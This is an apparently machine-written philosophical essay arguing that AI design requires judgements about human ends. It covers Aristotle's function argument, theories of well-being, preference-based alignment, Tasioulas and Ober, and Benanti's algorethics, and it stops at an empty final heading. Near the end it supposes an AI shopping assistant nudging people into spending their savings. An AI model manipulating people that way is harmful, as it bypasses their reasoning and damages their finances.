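# What AI is for: human ends, the flourishing life and the virtues it requires

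## Ends, means and the flourishing life

The ends-first view of artificial intelligence (AI) holds that nobody can design an AI system well without first judging what human life is for. An "end" is the purpose of an action or artefact. The Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti defends a Catholic version of the view, and secular versions draw on Aristotle and modern theories of well-being. Some people who work on AI safety reply that we urgently need to make powerful systems controllable at all, before asking what makes a good life. Many liberals reply that people should choose their own ends and engineers should not interfere.

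An example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrates the dispute. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The machinery keeps producing until the owner has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and goes bankrupt before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. The system works perfectly by the measure in its program, but the program left out the owner's purposes, which were to sell the bottles and make a living from the sales.

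### Means, ends and the archer

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the idea that every craft and every deliberate action aims at some good: medicine at health, shipbuilding at a ship, generalship at victory. Some ends are products, like the ship, and others are the activity itself. Some crafts also serve other crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding in an army serves the general's strategy. Aristotle ranks the end of the governing craft above the ends of the crafts beneath it, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. To judge whether a bridle is good, its maker has to know what riding requires.

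Aristotle argues that a chain of this kind has to stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and leave our desire "empty and vain". So there must be a final end, something we want for its own sake. Knowing what it is would help us a great deal, just as archers are more likely to hit a mark if they have one to aim at. The ends-first view applies roughly the same idea to engineering, since we can keep improving a tool without learning what to use it for.

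The argument shows only that each chain of purposes ends somewhere, which leaves open whether they all end in the same place. Aristotle seems aware of this, since he puts the point with an "if" and a few chapters later allows for several final ends, in which case we are looking for the most final of them. He also warns that ethics can give only an outline, made of claims that hold for the most part, and that an educated person will not expect mathematical precision from it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to specify the final end as a formula for a machine.

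For Aristotle, the most final end is happiness, which we never choose for the sake of anything else. We choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things, and honour and pleasure partly for themselves and partly because we think they will make us happy. Many translators now render his word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, as "flourishing", since "happiness" suggests a mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that he uses the word as a substitute for "living well", and that it evaluates a life.

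### The function argument

Aristotle admits that calling flourishing the highest good is close to a platitude. He therefore tries to work out what flourishing consists in by asking what the *ergon* (function, or characteristic work) of a human being is.

1. For anything that has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. This is true of a flute-player or a sculptor.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do the eye, the hand and the foot, so it would be odd if the human being as such had none.
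3. The function must be something peculiar to humans. That rules out nutrition and growth, which we share with plants, and perception, which we share with horses and oxen. What remains is an active life guided by reason.
4. A thing and a good thing of the same kind have the same function, except that the good one performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre; a good lyre-player plays it well.
5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
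6. So the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", and if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete.

Aristotle defines happiness as virtuous activity "in a complete life", because a short period of happiness is not enough to make a person happy. He specifies activity because someone could have every virtue and sleep through life. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete, even if some spectators are stronger. Virtue is also not enough by itself, since it is hard to act well without friends, money or some power, and Aristotle thinks that great misfortune can keep even a good person from being fully happy.

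Most readers balk at step 2, the claim that human beings have a function. In a reconstruction for students, Boise State University (2021) bases this step on two appeals to absurdity. The first is that it would be absurd for every craftsman to have a function but for the human being, which is what every craftsman essentially is, to have none. The second is that it would be absurd for every organ to have a function but for the whole person to have none. Neither possibility seems absurd to common sense after a minute's thought.

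 People take up carpentry and can put it down again, and a whole can lack a feature that every one of its parts has.

The standard objection goes further and denies that humans have a function at all. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, defends Aristotle against it. One critic whom Korsgaard quotes, W. F. R. Hardie, thought the inference would go through only if a man were "an instrument designed for some use". Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, had already made a similar point with a paper-knife. The artisan knows what the knife is for before making it. If no God conceived human beings in that way, then people exist first and define themselves afterwards, and there is no human nature to consult. (A believer can of course run the comparison in the other direction.)

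Korsgaard replies that "function" here means how a thing does what it does, not a purpose, so human beings can have a function without anyone having designed them. On her view, human beings act by making rational choices, based on some conception of which actions are worth doing for the sake of which ends, and their good consists in doing this well. In an interview with Heckel, *How can digital technology contribute to human flourishing?*, the philosopher John Schwenkler says more plainly that what it is to flourish depends on the kind of living thing, so it differs for a dog, an amoeba and an oak. For humans, he says, it includes using their minds well and living together in societies that also flourish.

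This seems a good answer to Hardie, since a vet can tell a thriving dog from a sickly one without any theory about what dogs are for. The answer may even narrow the gap with Sartre, because his self-defining chooser looks rather like Korsgaard's account of how humans function. Translating *ergon* as "function" is also part of the trouble. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, points out that for Aristotle the *ergon* of an eye is seeing, but the *ergon* of a sculptor is a sculpture, and reads the argument as a search for the best thing a human can achieve. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, finds that Aristotle reaches the conclusion of his parallel argument in that treatise without invoking a human function.

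The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* raises a different objection, that Aristotle appears to conflate what is good *for* a person with what is morally good. I can agree that a fine example of humanity will be just and brave, and still insist that pleasure or power would be better for me. Redefining "function" does not answer this objection. Whatever support Aristotle has here comes mostly from the portraits of virtuous and vicious people in the rest of the book, which readers have to check against the lives they know.

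### What a virtue is

The definition of flourishing depends on the word "virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* defines a virtue as an excellent trait of character, a disposition so well entrenched that it goes "all the way down", unlike a habit. A virtue involves feeling and judgement as well as conduct.

Aristotle thinks we acquire virtues of character as we acquire crafts, by practice. People become builders by building and brave by doing brave things. But a builder has done the job if the house stands, whatever the builder's state of mind, whereas being just takes more than doing just acts. A just person must also know what he or she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. So someone who does the right thing only on instruction or by luck does not yet have the virtue.

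Each such virtue lies between too much and too little, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The right amount depends on the person and the occasion, so it can't be found by averaging. Ten pounds of food may be too much for a beginner in athletics and two pounds too little, but it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six for everyone, since six would be too little for the wrestler Milo. Finding the right response takes practical wisdom, the virtue of judging what is good to do in a particular situation, and Aristotle thinks no rule can replace it.

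### Four accounts of a good life

Aristotle's account of what makes a life go well is one of several. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided them into three kinds: hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. Perfectionism, the family of theories closest to Aristotle's, often counts as an objective list theory, but its explanation of *why* things are good is distinctive enough to treat separately.

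A slightly expanded version of one of Parfit's examples shows the differences. A man tries hard to give his children a good start, then goes into exile, where no news of them can reach him. He lives contentedly, sure that he did well by them. In fact, partly through his mistakes, one child is unemployable because of the education he chose, another has had a breakdown, and a third has become a petty thief. How good was his life?

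Hedonists, who take well-being to be the balance of pleasure over pain, will say his life was as good as it felt, because what he never learned could not harm him.

Desire theorists disagree. On the version Parfit calls the Success Theory, a person's life goes well when their desires about it come true. This man wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't, so his life went worse, whether or not he knew.

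Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, and being a good parent. Our exile lacks at least two of these. If he had never cared about being a good father, a list theorist would still say he is worse off for not being one, but a desire theorist would not.

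Perfectionists say that something is good for us because it perfects human nature, so they will want to know how he exercised his human capacities, and in particular whether he judged badly as a father or judged well and had bad luck. For a perfectionist of Aristotle's sort, bad judgment would be a failure at the centre of his life. Bad luck would matter less, but it would still matter, since Aristotle names bad children among the misfortunes that make happiness unlikely.

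Philosophers have not settled on any of these families. They usually object to hedonism by citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in without knowing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just experience writing it. Hedonists can answer that this intuition itself helps people get pleasure, since those who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it. *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonists because of one thought experiment.

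Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, and they are also easier to apply. Economists found pleasure hard to measure and compare but could observe choices, so they came to treat a person's good as the satisfaction of the preferences those choices reveal. The difficulty is that people can want strange things. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who prefers to count blades of grass.

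Objective lists handle the grass-counter easily, but they invite the charge that it is élitist for a philosopher to call this life bad for someone who likes it. A partial answer is that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them. Someone could hold a very demanding theory of the good life and still strictly oppose paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. Parfit also suggested a compromise, on which the best thing for someone is to have knowledge, love and rational activity while strongly wanting them, and either half alone might be worth little.

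### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's worry about the bottle factory does not depend on any of these theories. By 1960, machines that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that machines could act in ways their designers did not understand, and that people might notice a problem too late to step in. If people cannot interfere effectively once the machine has started, he wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine trained on a war game with the wrong rules for victory might likewise sacrifice national survival to win on points. These are examples of destructive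 optimisation, in which pursuing a badly specified goal ruins things the goal left out.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, trace the modern problem of alignment back to Wiener's sentence. They describe it as the question of how to align AI systems properly with human values and keep them amenable to human control. This description is broad and could include most of ethics. Narrow alignment is the smaller goal of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, without destructive side effects. For example, a narrowly aligned bottle factory would stop making bottles when the orders ran out.

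It could also be making bottles for something nobody should want. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention Baron Haussmann's redesign of Paris, whose open boulevards helped troops move and made protest harder. If that was the intention, the redesign succeeded, but a Parisian could still object to its purpose.

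## Why designing a system requires a judgement about ends

A Parisian who disliked the boulevards at least knew whom to blame. The purposes of an AI system are often harder to trace, because many of them enter through small technical decisions about what to measure and what counts as a good result. The ends-first argument starts from those decisions:

1. Whoever designs a system measures some of its results and favours some results over others.
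2. To favour some results over others is to rank goods, since more of one usually costs some of another.
3. A ranking of goods presupposes some view of what is good for people.
4. So designers either judge that view openly or adopt one without examining it.

Paolo Benanti gives the argument a Catholic form, but nothing in these steps depends on religion.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells users that it wants them to "thrive in all the ways you want". It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also checks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, and takes that as a sign that the product is useful. But a daily return could also mean that someone can no longer manage without it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that even technical choices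 are value-laden, because they tend to promote features that the builders think desirable. Some of these choices hardly affect anyone's life, as when a programmer makes a sorting routine faster by using more memory. The argument matters more for systems that have a greater effect on how people live.

On the second step, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that choosing any metric means deciding what is "good enough", which errors matter, and to whom. A fall detector sensitive enough to catch every fall will also wake people with false alarms, so whoever sets its threshold has to weigh lost sleep against missed injuries such as broken hips.

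The third step is weaker. A company, such as a cigarette maker, can rank its designs by revenue without any view about what is good for its customers. The ranking presupposes only a view of what is good for the company. I think the step works better as a claim about justification. A company that tells customers or a regulator that its product is good for people owes them some account of what "good for people" means. Even then, a designer might answer that people are entitled to decide this for themselves, which is a view about who has authority and may not be a view about the good.

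The conclusion also omits the option of borrowing a view that other people have examined, as an engineer who follows a building code borrows a judgement about acceptable risk. And designers can make some judgements openly without making all of them. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has made its choice of values public but left most of the ranking for later. It publishes a "constitution" that sets out its vision of the values of its model, Claude, and uses the document in training. A critic writing in Lawfare counted at least fourteen competing values in it, listed "in no particular order", and complained that Claude has to weigh them.

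### Two care-home assistants

To see how much judgement a ranking needs, suppose a care home is choosing between two AI assistants that keep residents company and help the staff with routine work.

| | Staff hours saved per week | Residents' rating out of 10 | Change in family visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 8 | −3 |
| Assistant B | 8 | 7 | +1 |

The home scores each assistant with a formula:

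score = hours + 2 × satisfaction + *k* × change in visits

Assistant A gets 20 + 16 − 3*k*, or 36 − 3*k*. Assistant B gets 8 + 14 + *k*, or 22 + *k*. So B has the higher total when *k* is greater than 3.5.

*k* is the number of saved staff hours that one family visit is worth. A designer who leaves visits out of the formula has still chosen a value for *k*, zero, and A wins by 36 to 22. The weight of 2 on satisfaction is also a judgement. If we replace it with *w*, the threshold for *k* becomes 3 + *w*/4, so a home that gave satisfaction a weight of 10 would choose B only if it valued a visit at more than 5.5 hours. The saved hours are also only a means. They are worth a lot if the staff spend them at bedsides, and perhaps much less to the residents if the owner uses them to cut a job.

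*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) observes that an algorithm optimises a single number while an institution has several values to serve, so somebody has to choose among models according to the priorities of the people involved.

Perhaps the home could get *k* from data. Researchers do infer people's values from their choices, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model for doing this in machine learning, called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that someone chooses an option *c* is proportional to exp(β × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*), the expected utility of *c*, measures how much the person values its likely results. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they value. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose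 the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose 73% of the homes that compare our two assistants buy A. Under the model, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β × (14 − 4*k*)). The observed odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, so β × (14 − 4*k*) must be about 1. If β is 1, *k* is 3.25. If β is 0.1, *k* is 1. If β is −1, *k* is 3.75, homes tend to choose against their own values, and most of them bought the assistant that is worse by those values.

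Researchers could narrow this down by observing more choices, but only if they also made assumptions about the mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out the silly hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, even if we prefer simpler explanations.

Even a perfect estimate would only show how many visits managers would give up to save staff time. The residents made none of those purchases. Usage logs would show how often residents talk to the assistant, and it would be better to survey them about visits directly. But *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system. A resident who has got used to seeing less of her family may give a high rating to the assistant that filled the gap. The home can use all of this as evidence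 about *k*, but it still has to decide whose choices count and under what conditions, which it can't determine from usage data alone.

### A full theory or a partial judgement

The home only needs to know whether *k* is above 3.5, not its exact value. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can therefore all choose B. A hedonist might put *k* above 3.5 because visits are the happiest hours of a resident's week, a desire theorist because residents want to see their children, and an objective list theorist because love within a family is good for people.

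So if "some view" means a full theory of the good life, the third step is false, because people rank goods every day without one. If it means a partial judgement, the step is much more plausible, but the conclusion is weaker. To "judge openly" might then require only a paragraph in a design document explaining why the home values a visit at more than three and a half hours of staff time.

For a narrow tool, I think partial judgements should satisfy someone who holds the ends-first view. But partial judgements can conflict. If the manager thinks a visit is worth three hours and a resident's daughter thinks it is worth five, they will have to reason with each other about what visits are for. A system that advises someone about work, family and health for years will meet many more of these conflicts than a scheduling tool, so its designers will need a larger part of a theory of ends.

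Some proposals are deliberately partial. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects alignment with aggregated human preferences, arguing that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes that developers aim for competence within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for legitimate trade-offs once those constraints are met. This seems a reasonable minimum, but both of our assistants could meet it, so the home would still have to choose between them.

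### Tasioulas against maximising preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas says he thinks people in AI have mostly adopted an end without examining it. He suspects that their default is a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is the one that maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which he reads as treating this principle almost as an axiom. He adds that economists and governments often hold a version of the same view, with wealth as a more measurable proxy for preference fulfilment.

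Tasioulas has two objections. The first is that weighing preferences against each other can override rights. If enough Romans want to watch Christians being fed to the lions, their preferences could outweigh those of the few Christians. The second is that the preferences themselves may be racist or sexist, rest on false or incomplete information, or be adaptations to oppression. Ethics has to ask what our preferences should be, so it can't treat them as what finally determines value. Tasioulas says Russell reaches this question only in the last few pages.

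The lions example is a problem for adding up preferences across people, and equally for adding up pleasure. So someone could believe firmly in rights and still hold that each person's own good consists in getting what he or she wants. Only the objection about oppression threatens this claim. If a woman has learned to want very little because she was never offered more, it sounds wrong to say that her life goes well as soon as she gets it.

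In place of maximisation Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics with three elements: pluralism, procedures and participation.

*Pluralism* means that neither well-being nor morality reduces to a single value. A good life can include achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, fairness and charity. These goods can also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every mixture of them. Teaching may be a better career for someone than surgery, even if no career is the best one for them.

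If Tasioulas is right about this, there may be no correct value of *k*, only a range that reasonable people can defend. The home can still use that range to choose an assistant. If the range runs from 2 to 6, either assistant is acceptable and the home may pick one. If it starts at 4, A is unacceptable.

Tasioulas's own example is bail. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail decisions basically as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas replies that the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependants also matter. Some of the variation between judges that looks like error may therefore be acceptable disagreement.

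Procedures matter as well as outcomes. A cancer patient mostly wants the most accurate diagnosis, and may not care whether a person or a machine produces it. In criminal sentencing, the procedure seems to matter more. Tasioulas thinks we would lose something by using a robot judge, even one less biased than a human, because the rule of law involves reciprocity among fellow citizens, and a machine can't be held accountable as a human judge can.

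*Participation* is the element closest to Aristotle. Tasioulas holds that well-being consists centrally in engaging successfully with valuable pursuits, which nobody can do for someone else. If well-being were just pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could in principle provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. A defender of the preference view can reply, as with the experience machine, that most people would refuse the drug. The two views then differ over someone who would welcome it.

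### AI as an intelligent tool

Tasioulas developed a more positive account with Josiah Ober, a scholar of ancient Greek democracy. *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) starts from the human capacities to live with others, to reason about ends as well as means, and to communicate. People flourish by exercising these capacities freely, and the purpose of a political community is to provide the conditions for every member to do so.

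In practice, this means asking what good any AI project is supposed to bring about. Economic growth and innovation don't count as answers, because weapons of mass destruction can be innovative and sales of addictive narcotics can add to growth. Ober and Tasioulas also object to treating ethics as a list of restrictions on technology. They describe a lecture in which Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, explained how his AlphaFold system predicts the structure of proteins. Near the end, he turned to "ethical issues" such as privacy. They think the lecture had been about ethics from the beginning, because health and scientific understanding are among the great goods of human life.

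Ober and Tasioulas conclude that AI systems should be "intelligent tools", which people use only after settling on worthwhile ends and acceptable means. Aristotle used this idea to defend slavery, supposing that some people could carry out a master's plan but could not deliberate about ends. He remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and he admitted that observers could not tell these "natural slaves" from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas take the failure of his theory as a warning against building machines with human-like reason, because it would be wrong to use such machines as tools.

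Work is their most developed case. They are happy for machines to take over dangerous or degrading tasks. But work also gives people achievement, a kind of friendship with colleagues and the self-esteem that lets citizens face each other as equals, and a universal basic income would replace only the wages. They don't think games could fill the gap for most people either, because getting a ball into a hole is a trivial goal, unlike the goals of a nurse or a plumber. In the care home, this is a reason to ask *which* 20 hours assistant A saves. Saving hours of form-filling is a clear gain, but hours of conversation with residents might be the part of the job that staff and residents would miss most.

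The claim about games is easy to dispute, since many retired people seem content with golf. But the white paper is less dogmatic than a summary may make it sound. It rejects Aristotle's preference for a life of contemplation, calls its account of human nature "provisional and fallible", and treats many ethical questions as likely to have several acceptable answers. So the leading secular Aristotelians in this debate don't claim to have a complete theory of the good life either.

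*Tool or Tyrant*, a response from the Cosmos Institute, which helped fund the white paper, accepts the idea of an intelligent tool but raises a concern about "soft despotism", a gradual loss of autonomy to centralising forces. Ober and Tasioulas's partial answer is that virtue requires free choice, so a state cannot produce it by coercion. This limits what governments may do with an account of flourishing, but it does less to limit a company whose product influences millions of people without coercing them.

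### The critique from within alignment research

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions without starting from Aristotle. They identify a "preferentist" approach to alignment, made up of four ideas:

- Human behaviour is roughly the maximisation of preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and so should AI systems.
- An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
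- An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their preferences in aggregate.

Their central complaint is that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer values, such as honesty, beauty or health. Suppose the care home knows only that a resident prefers assistant B to assistant A. She may prefer B because she wants to see her son more often, or because she dislikes A's voice. The home needs to know which before it can guess what she would think of assistant C. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism and calls for "thick" models of value that represent people's reasons.

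Preferences can also be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person might prefer neither option without being indifferent, since a small improvement to one of them wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number and so must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal. An AI system built on a utility function could push the person towards an answer they have not reached.

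I think the most interesting part of the paper is its reinterpretation of what developers already do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they then train the first model to score well on the predictions. The raters are usually judging how helpful, truthful or harmless an answer is, not what they want for their own lives. So although developers often describe RLHF as alignment with human preferences, they are in effect training the system to meet the standards of a role.

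Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the right target, and that the people a system affects should negotiate the standards. On their account, a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It helps with a hard choice without trying to optimise the person's life, and it may refuse a request to harm someone else. Preferences remain useful as proxies for values. The proposal deliberately avoids any universal ranking of outcomes, so it is not Aristotelian. But it supports the modest form of the ends-first argument, because anyone who says what a good assistant does is making a partial judgement about what assistance is for.

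Relying on the norms of a role doesn't get rid of hard choices, because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues, those norms can be incommensurable too. An assistant that ought to be both candid and kind to a dying resident, for example, will not always have a rule for how much of each to be. The paper also argues that preference-based methods will probably remain important, partly because behavioural data are abundant.

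### The best case for preferences

Careful defenders of preferences usually appeal to *informed* preferences, not to whatever people happen to click on. An informed preference is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. This standard deals with ignorance and with prejudices that depend on false beliefs. If a resident learns that she will probably get fewer visits with assistant A and still wants it, the home would need a very good reason to overrule her.

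Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they argue that it fails when someone's values have changed without their learning anything. A resident whose family stopped visiting, and who has taught herself not to mind, may know every relevant fact. We could add that preferences count only if people formed them freely and with real alternatives. That seems right, but then we have to say which influences on a person are acceptable, and we can't answer that from the preferences those influences produced.

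The other defence appeals to respect for persons. The resident may be wrong about what is good for her, but it is her life. Ober and Tasioulas reject utilitarianism but describe this part of its appeal fairly. It counts everyone's welfare equally, and by leaving less to judgement it gives less room to what Jeremy Bentham called "sinister interests". The care home's software designer also has prejudices and blind spots, and has more power than the residents. I find this the most persuasive argument for deferring to preferences. People who want designers to correct our adapted preferences rarely explain who would check the designers' own.

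But if the reason to follow preferences is respect, the resident's choice has authority because it is hers, whether or not getting what she wants makes her life go better. Tasioulas could accept most of that, since he values autonomy and participation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar middle position, treating preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard.

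Respect for one resident's choice also doesn't tell the home what to do when people disagree. The technical argument here is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

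*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The assumptions are strong, and anyone with incomplete preferences violates them. Even if we grant them, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the manager, a resident and her daughter agree about everything in the home's formula except *k*, which they put at 1, 5 and 6 respectively. With equal weights, the average is 4, and the home should choose B. If the manager's value counts double, the average falls to 3.25, and the home should choose A.

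Harsanyi argued for equal weights because a fair-minded person would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved. That is a moral argument about how to treat people, and the home would have to accept or reject it before using the three preferences to decide which assistant to buy.

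## Paolo Benanti and the Catholic argument

Whoever sets the weights in the care home's formula has power over the residents, who may never learn that the formula exists. Paolo Benanti usually starts from this kind of power. A Roman born in 1973, he dropped out of an engineering degree and joined the Franciscans. He later took a doctorate in moral theology at the Gregorian, a pontifical university in Rome, where he has taught the ethics of technology since 2008. The Japan Times (2024) called him the "go-to" AI ethicist of both the Vatican and the Italian government. In Roland Berger's interview *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, Benanti blames the media for the idea that he advises the Pope. He says he is "only a consultant", one of the professors who help write documents when the Holy See has a specific question. He also heads an Italian government commission on how AI affects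 journalism and publishing.

### The railway, the bridges and the car

Benanti thinks that making tools is part of being human, and that tools come from a surplus in human beings, who reach for more than their bodies alone can manage. A student, for example, takes notes because a lecture holds more than she can remember, and the notebook lets her keep it and pass it on. Benanti's view reverses a philosophical tradition that explains tools as compensation for weakness, in which humans make knives and coats because they have no claws or fur. He calls technology a gift, and he uses AI tools himself to study texts.

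But he denies that a tool is neutral until someone uses it. In *Algorethics*, a speech to a forum of religious leaders in Bali, Benanti (2022) argues that whether a technology helps or harms depends on more than how people use it, and that the other factors are hard to notice. *What Can AI Teach Us About Humanity?*, an account of a conversation with him, gives his simplest example. Whoever decides where a railway runs and stops also decides who gains access. A village with a stop can send its milk to the city and its sick to the hospital, while the next village can do neither by train, however carefully the trains are driven.

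In the newspaper *La Stampa*, Benanti (2024) makes the same point about Robert Moses, the official who controlled much of New York's public building in the mid-twentieth century. Benanti says that Moses believed the best part of the city should go to the best part of the population, by which he meant the wealthy white middle class, and that he planned Manhattan's streets and infrastructure accordingly. This can't be right as stated, because most of Manhattan's street grid follows a plan from 1811, long before Moses was born.

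The version that philosophers of technology know best is about bridges. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) examined the claim that structures and machines can "embody specific forms of power and authority". His most famous example was the low bridges over the parkways to Long Island. Buses could not fit under them, so poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, could not reach the beaches. Winner took the story from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. According to Bunk's *Robert Moses Helped Ruin Penn Station*, Caro depicted Moses as a racist who destroyed whole neighbourhoods to make room for highways, though many of the projects also met real needs.

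Later research contradicts the story about the bridges. New York already barred buses from its parkways by regulation, so higher bridges would not have let them through, and buses could reach the beaches by other roads. Moses may still have been a racist, but his bridges do not show that concrete can exclude people without help from the law, which was the point of the story.

The railway example still holds after this correction, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Benanti gives a better example, which doesn't depend on it either, in an interview with Navalpotro (2026), in *Paolo Benanti*. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on records of how people drive in Madrid. The car learns that drivers stop at red lights, as the engineers want. It may also learn that drivers brake later for children than for adults, because children are harder to see. Benanti calls both patterns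 a "systematic preference" in the data. Nobody set out to endanger children, but someone still has to judge which pattern is a rule to follow and which is a fault to remove, because the data doesn't distinguish them.

In the same interview he compares two uses of one kind of algorithm. A coffee factory can let a deep-learning system pick out mouldy beans even if no one can explain its choices, because the worst it can do is throw away good coffee. A hospital could use the same kind of system to decide which emergency patient to treat first. Benanti concludes that the problem is where people use the algorithm, and he calls this a question of social justice.

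He now seems to say that the algorithm itself is neutral, which is consistent with the railway example if he is judging a system where it is used, together with the people who run it and the people it affects. The bean-sorter doesn't order anyone's life until a hospital buys it. A developer who sells a general-purpose model can't foresee every such use, so on this view the hospital shares the responsibility.

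### Algorethics and the Rome Call

Benanti calls the ethical study and shaping of algorithms "algorethics". ThinkND's *Algorethics*, which introduces one of his lectures at the University of Notre Dame, dates the term to 2018 and describes it as a field that guides data scientists on issues such as transparency, biased data and accountability.

Its best-known product is the Rome Call for AI Ethics of February 2020. Benanti names the first signatories as Monsignor Paglia for the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations, and Italy's minister for innovation. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023. The signatories commit themselves to six principles. For a hospital that wants software to rank its emergency patients, the principles would mean roughly this:

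- *Transparency*: staff can explain to a patient why she is still waiting.
- *Inclusion*: the system also works for a patient who speaks no Italian.
- *Responsibility*: a particular person answers for its mistakes.
- *Impartiality*: it doesn't move people down the queue because of their sex or ethnicity.
- *Reliability*: it performs as well on a crowded Saturday night as it did in testing.
- *Security and privacy*: it keeps medical records safe.

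Most engineers would accept every principle, which helps explain how a church, a UN agency and two competing companies could all sign. But the principles barely cover what a system is for. A betting app could empty its customers' bank accounts while publishing its odds, welcoming people of every background, naming a responsible manager, treating all gamblers alike, never crashing and protecting their data.

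Benanti sees this gap himself. He points out that making a weapon carefully doesn't make it less dangerous. He also compares AI to a car: engineers can guarantee its stopping distance and show everyone how the brakes work, but neither helps the driver decide where to go. Algorethics supplies what he calls guardrails. He thinks the harder questions are about the destination and the purpose of the journey.

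In the *La Stampa* article, Benanti also takes from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that a law must be knowable, universal and general. He doubts that the rules by which intelligent machines govern people are any of these. In Worldcrunch's English version, he argues that publishing the code would not make the rules fully knowable, because the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a program can do things its code does not reveal. He adds that the rules are not universal, because the algorithm profiles its users, or general, because the machine obeys only the owner of the server.

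A shopkeeper could object that a private business may set its own rules and that customers who dislike them can go elsewhere. This seems right for a shop, but the test has more force where people can't leave, such as when a government office uses software to decide who gets a disability benefit.

Benanti also worries about influence that bypasses argument. Schiphol airport in Amsterdam was spending almost twice as much on cleaning the men's toilets as the women's. He says a sign asking men to aim better would have changed nothing, but a picture of a fly inside each urinal brought the cost down almost to that of the women's toilets. Unlike a sign, the fly changes men's behaviour without giving them anything to disagree with. This is harmless in a urinal, but an AI shopping assistant could use the same technique to get people to spend their savings. Benanti wants researchers to define and measure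 digital manipulation separately from persuasion, and he recommends treating AI as the law treats petrol, a dangerous substance that people use every day with the right precautions.

### How much Benanti says about the good life

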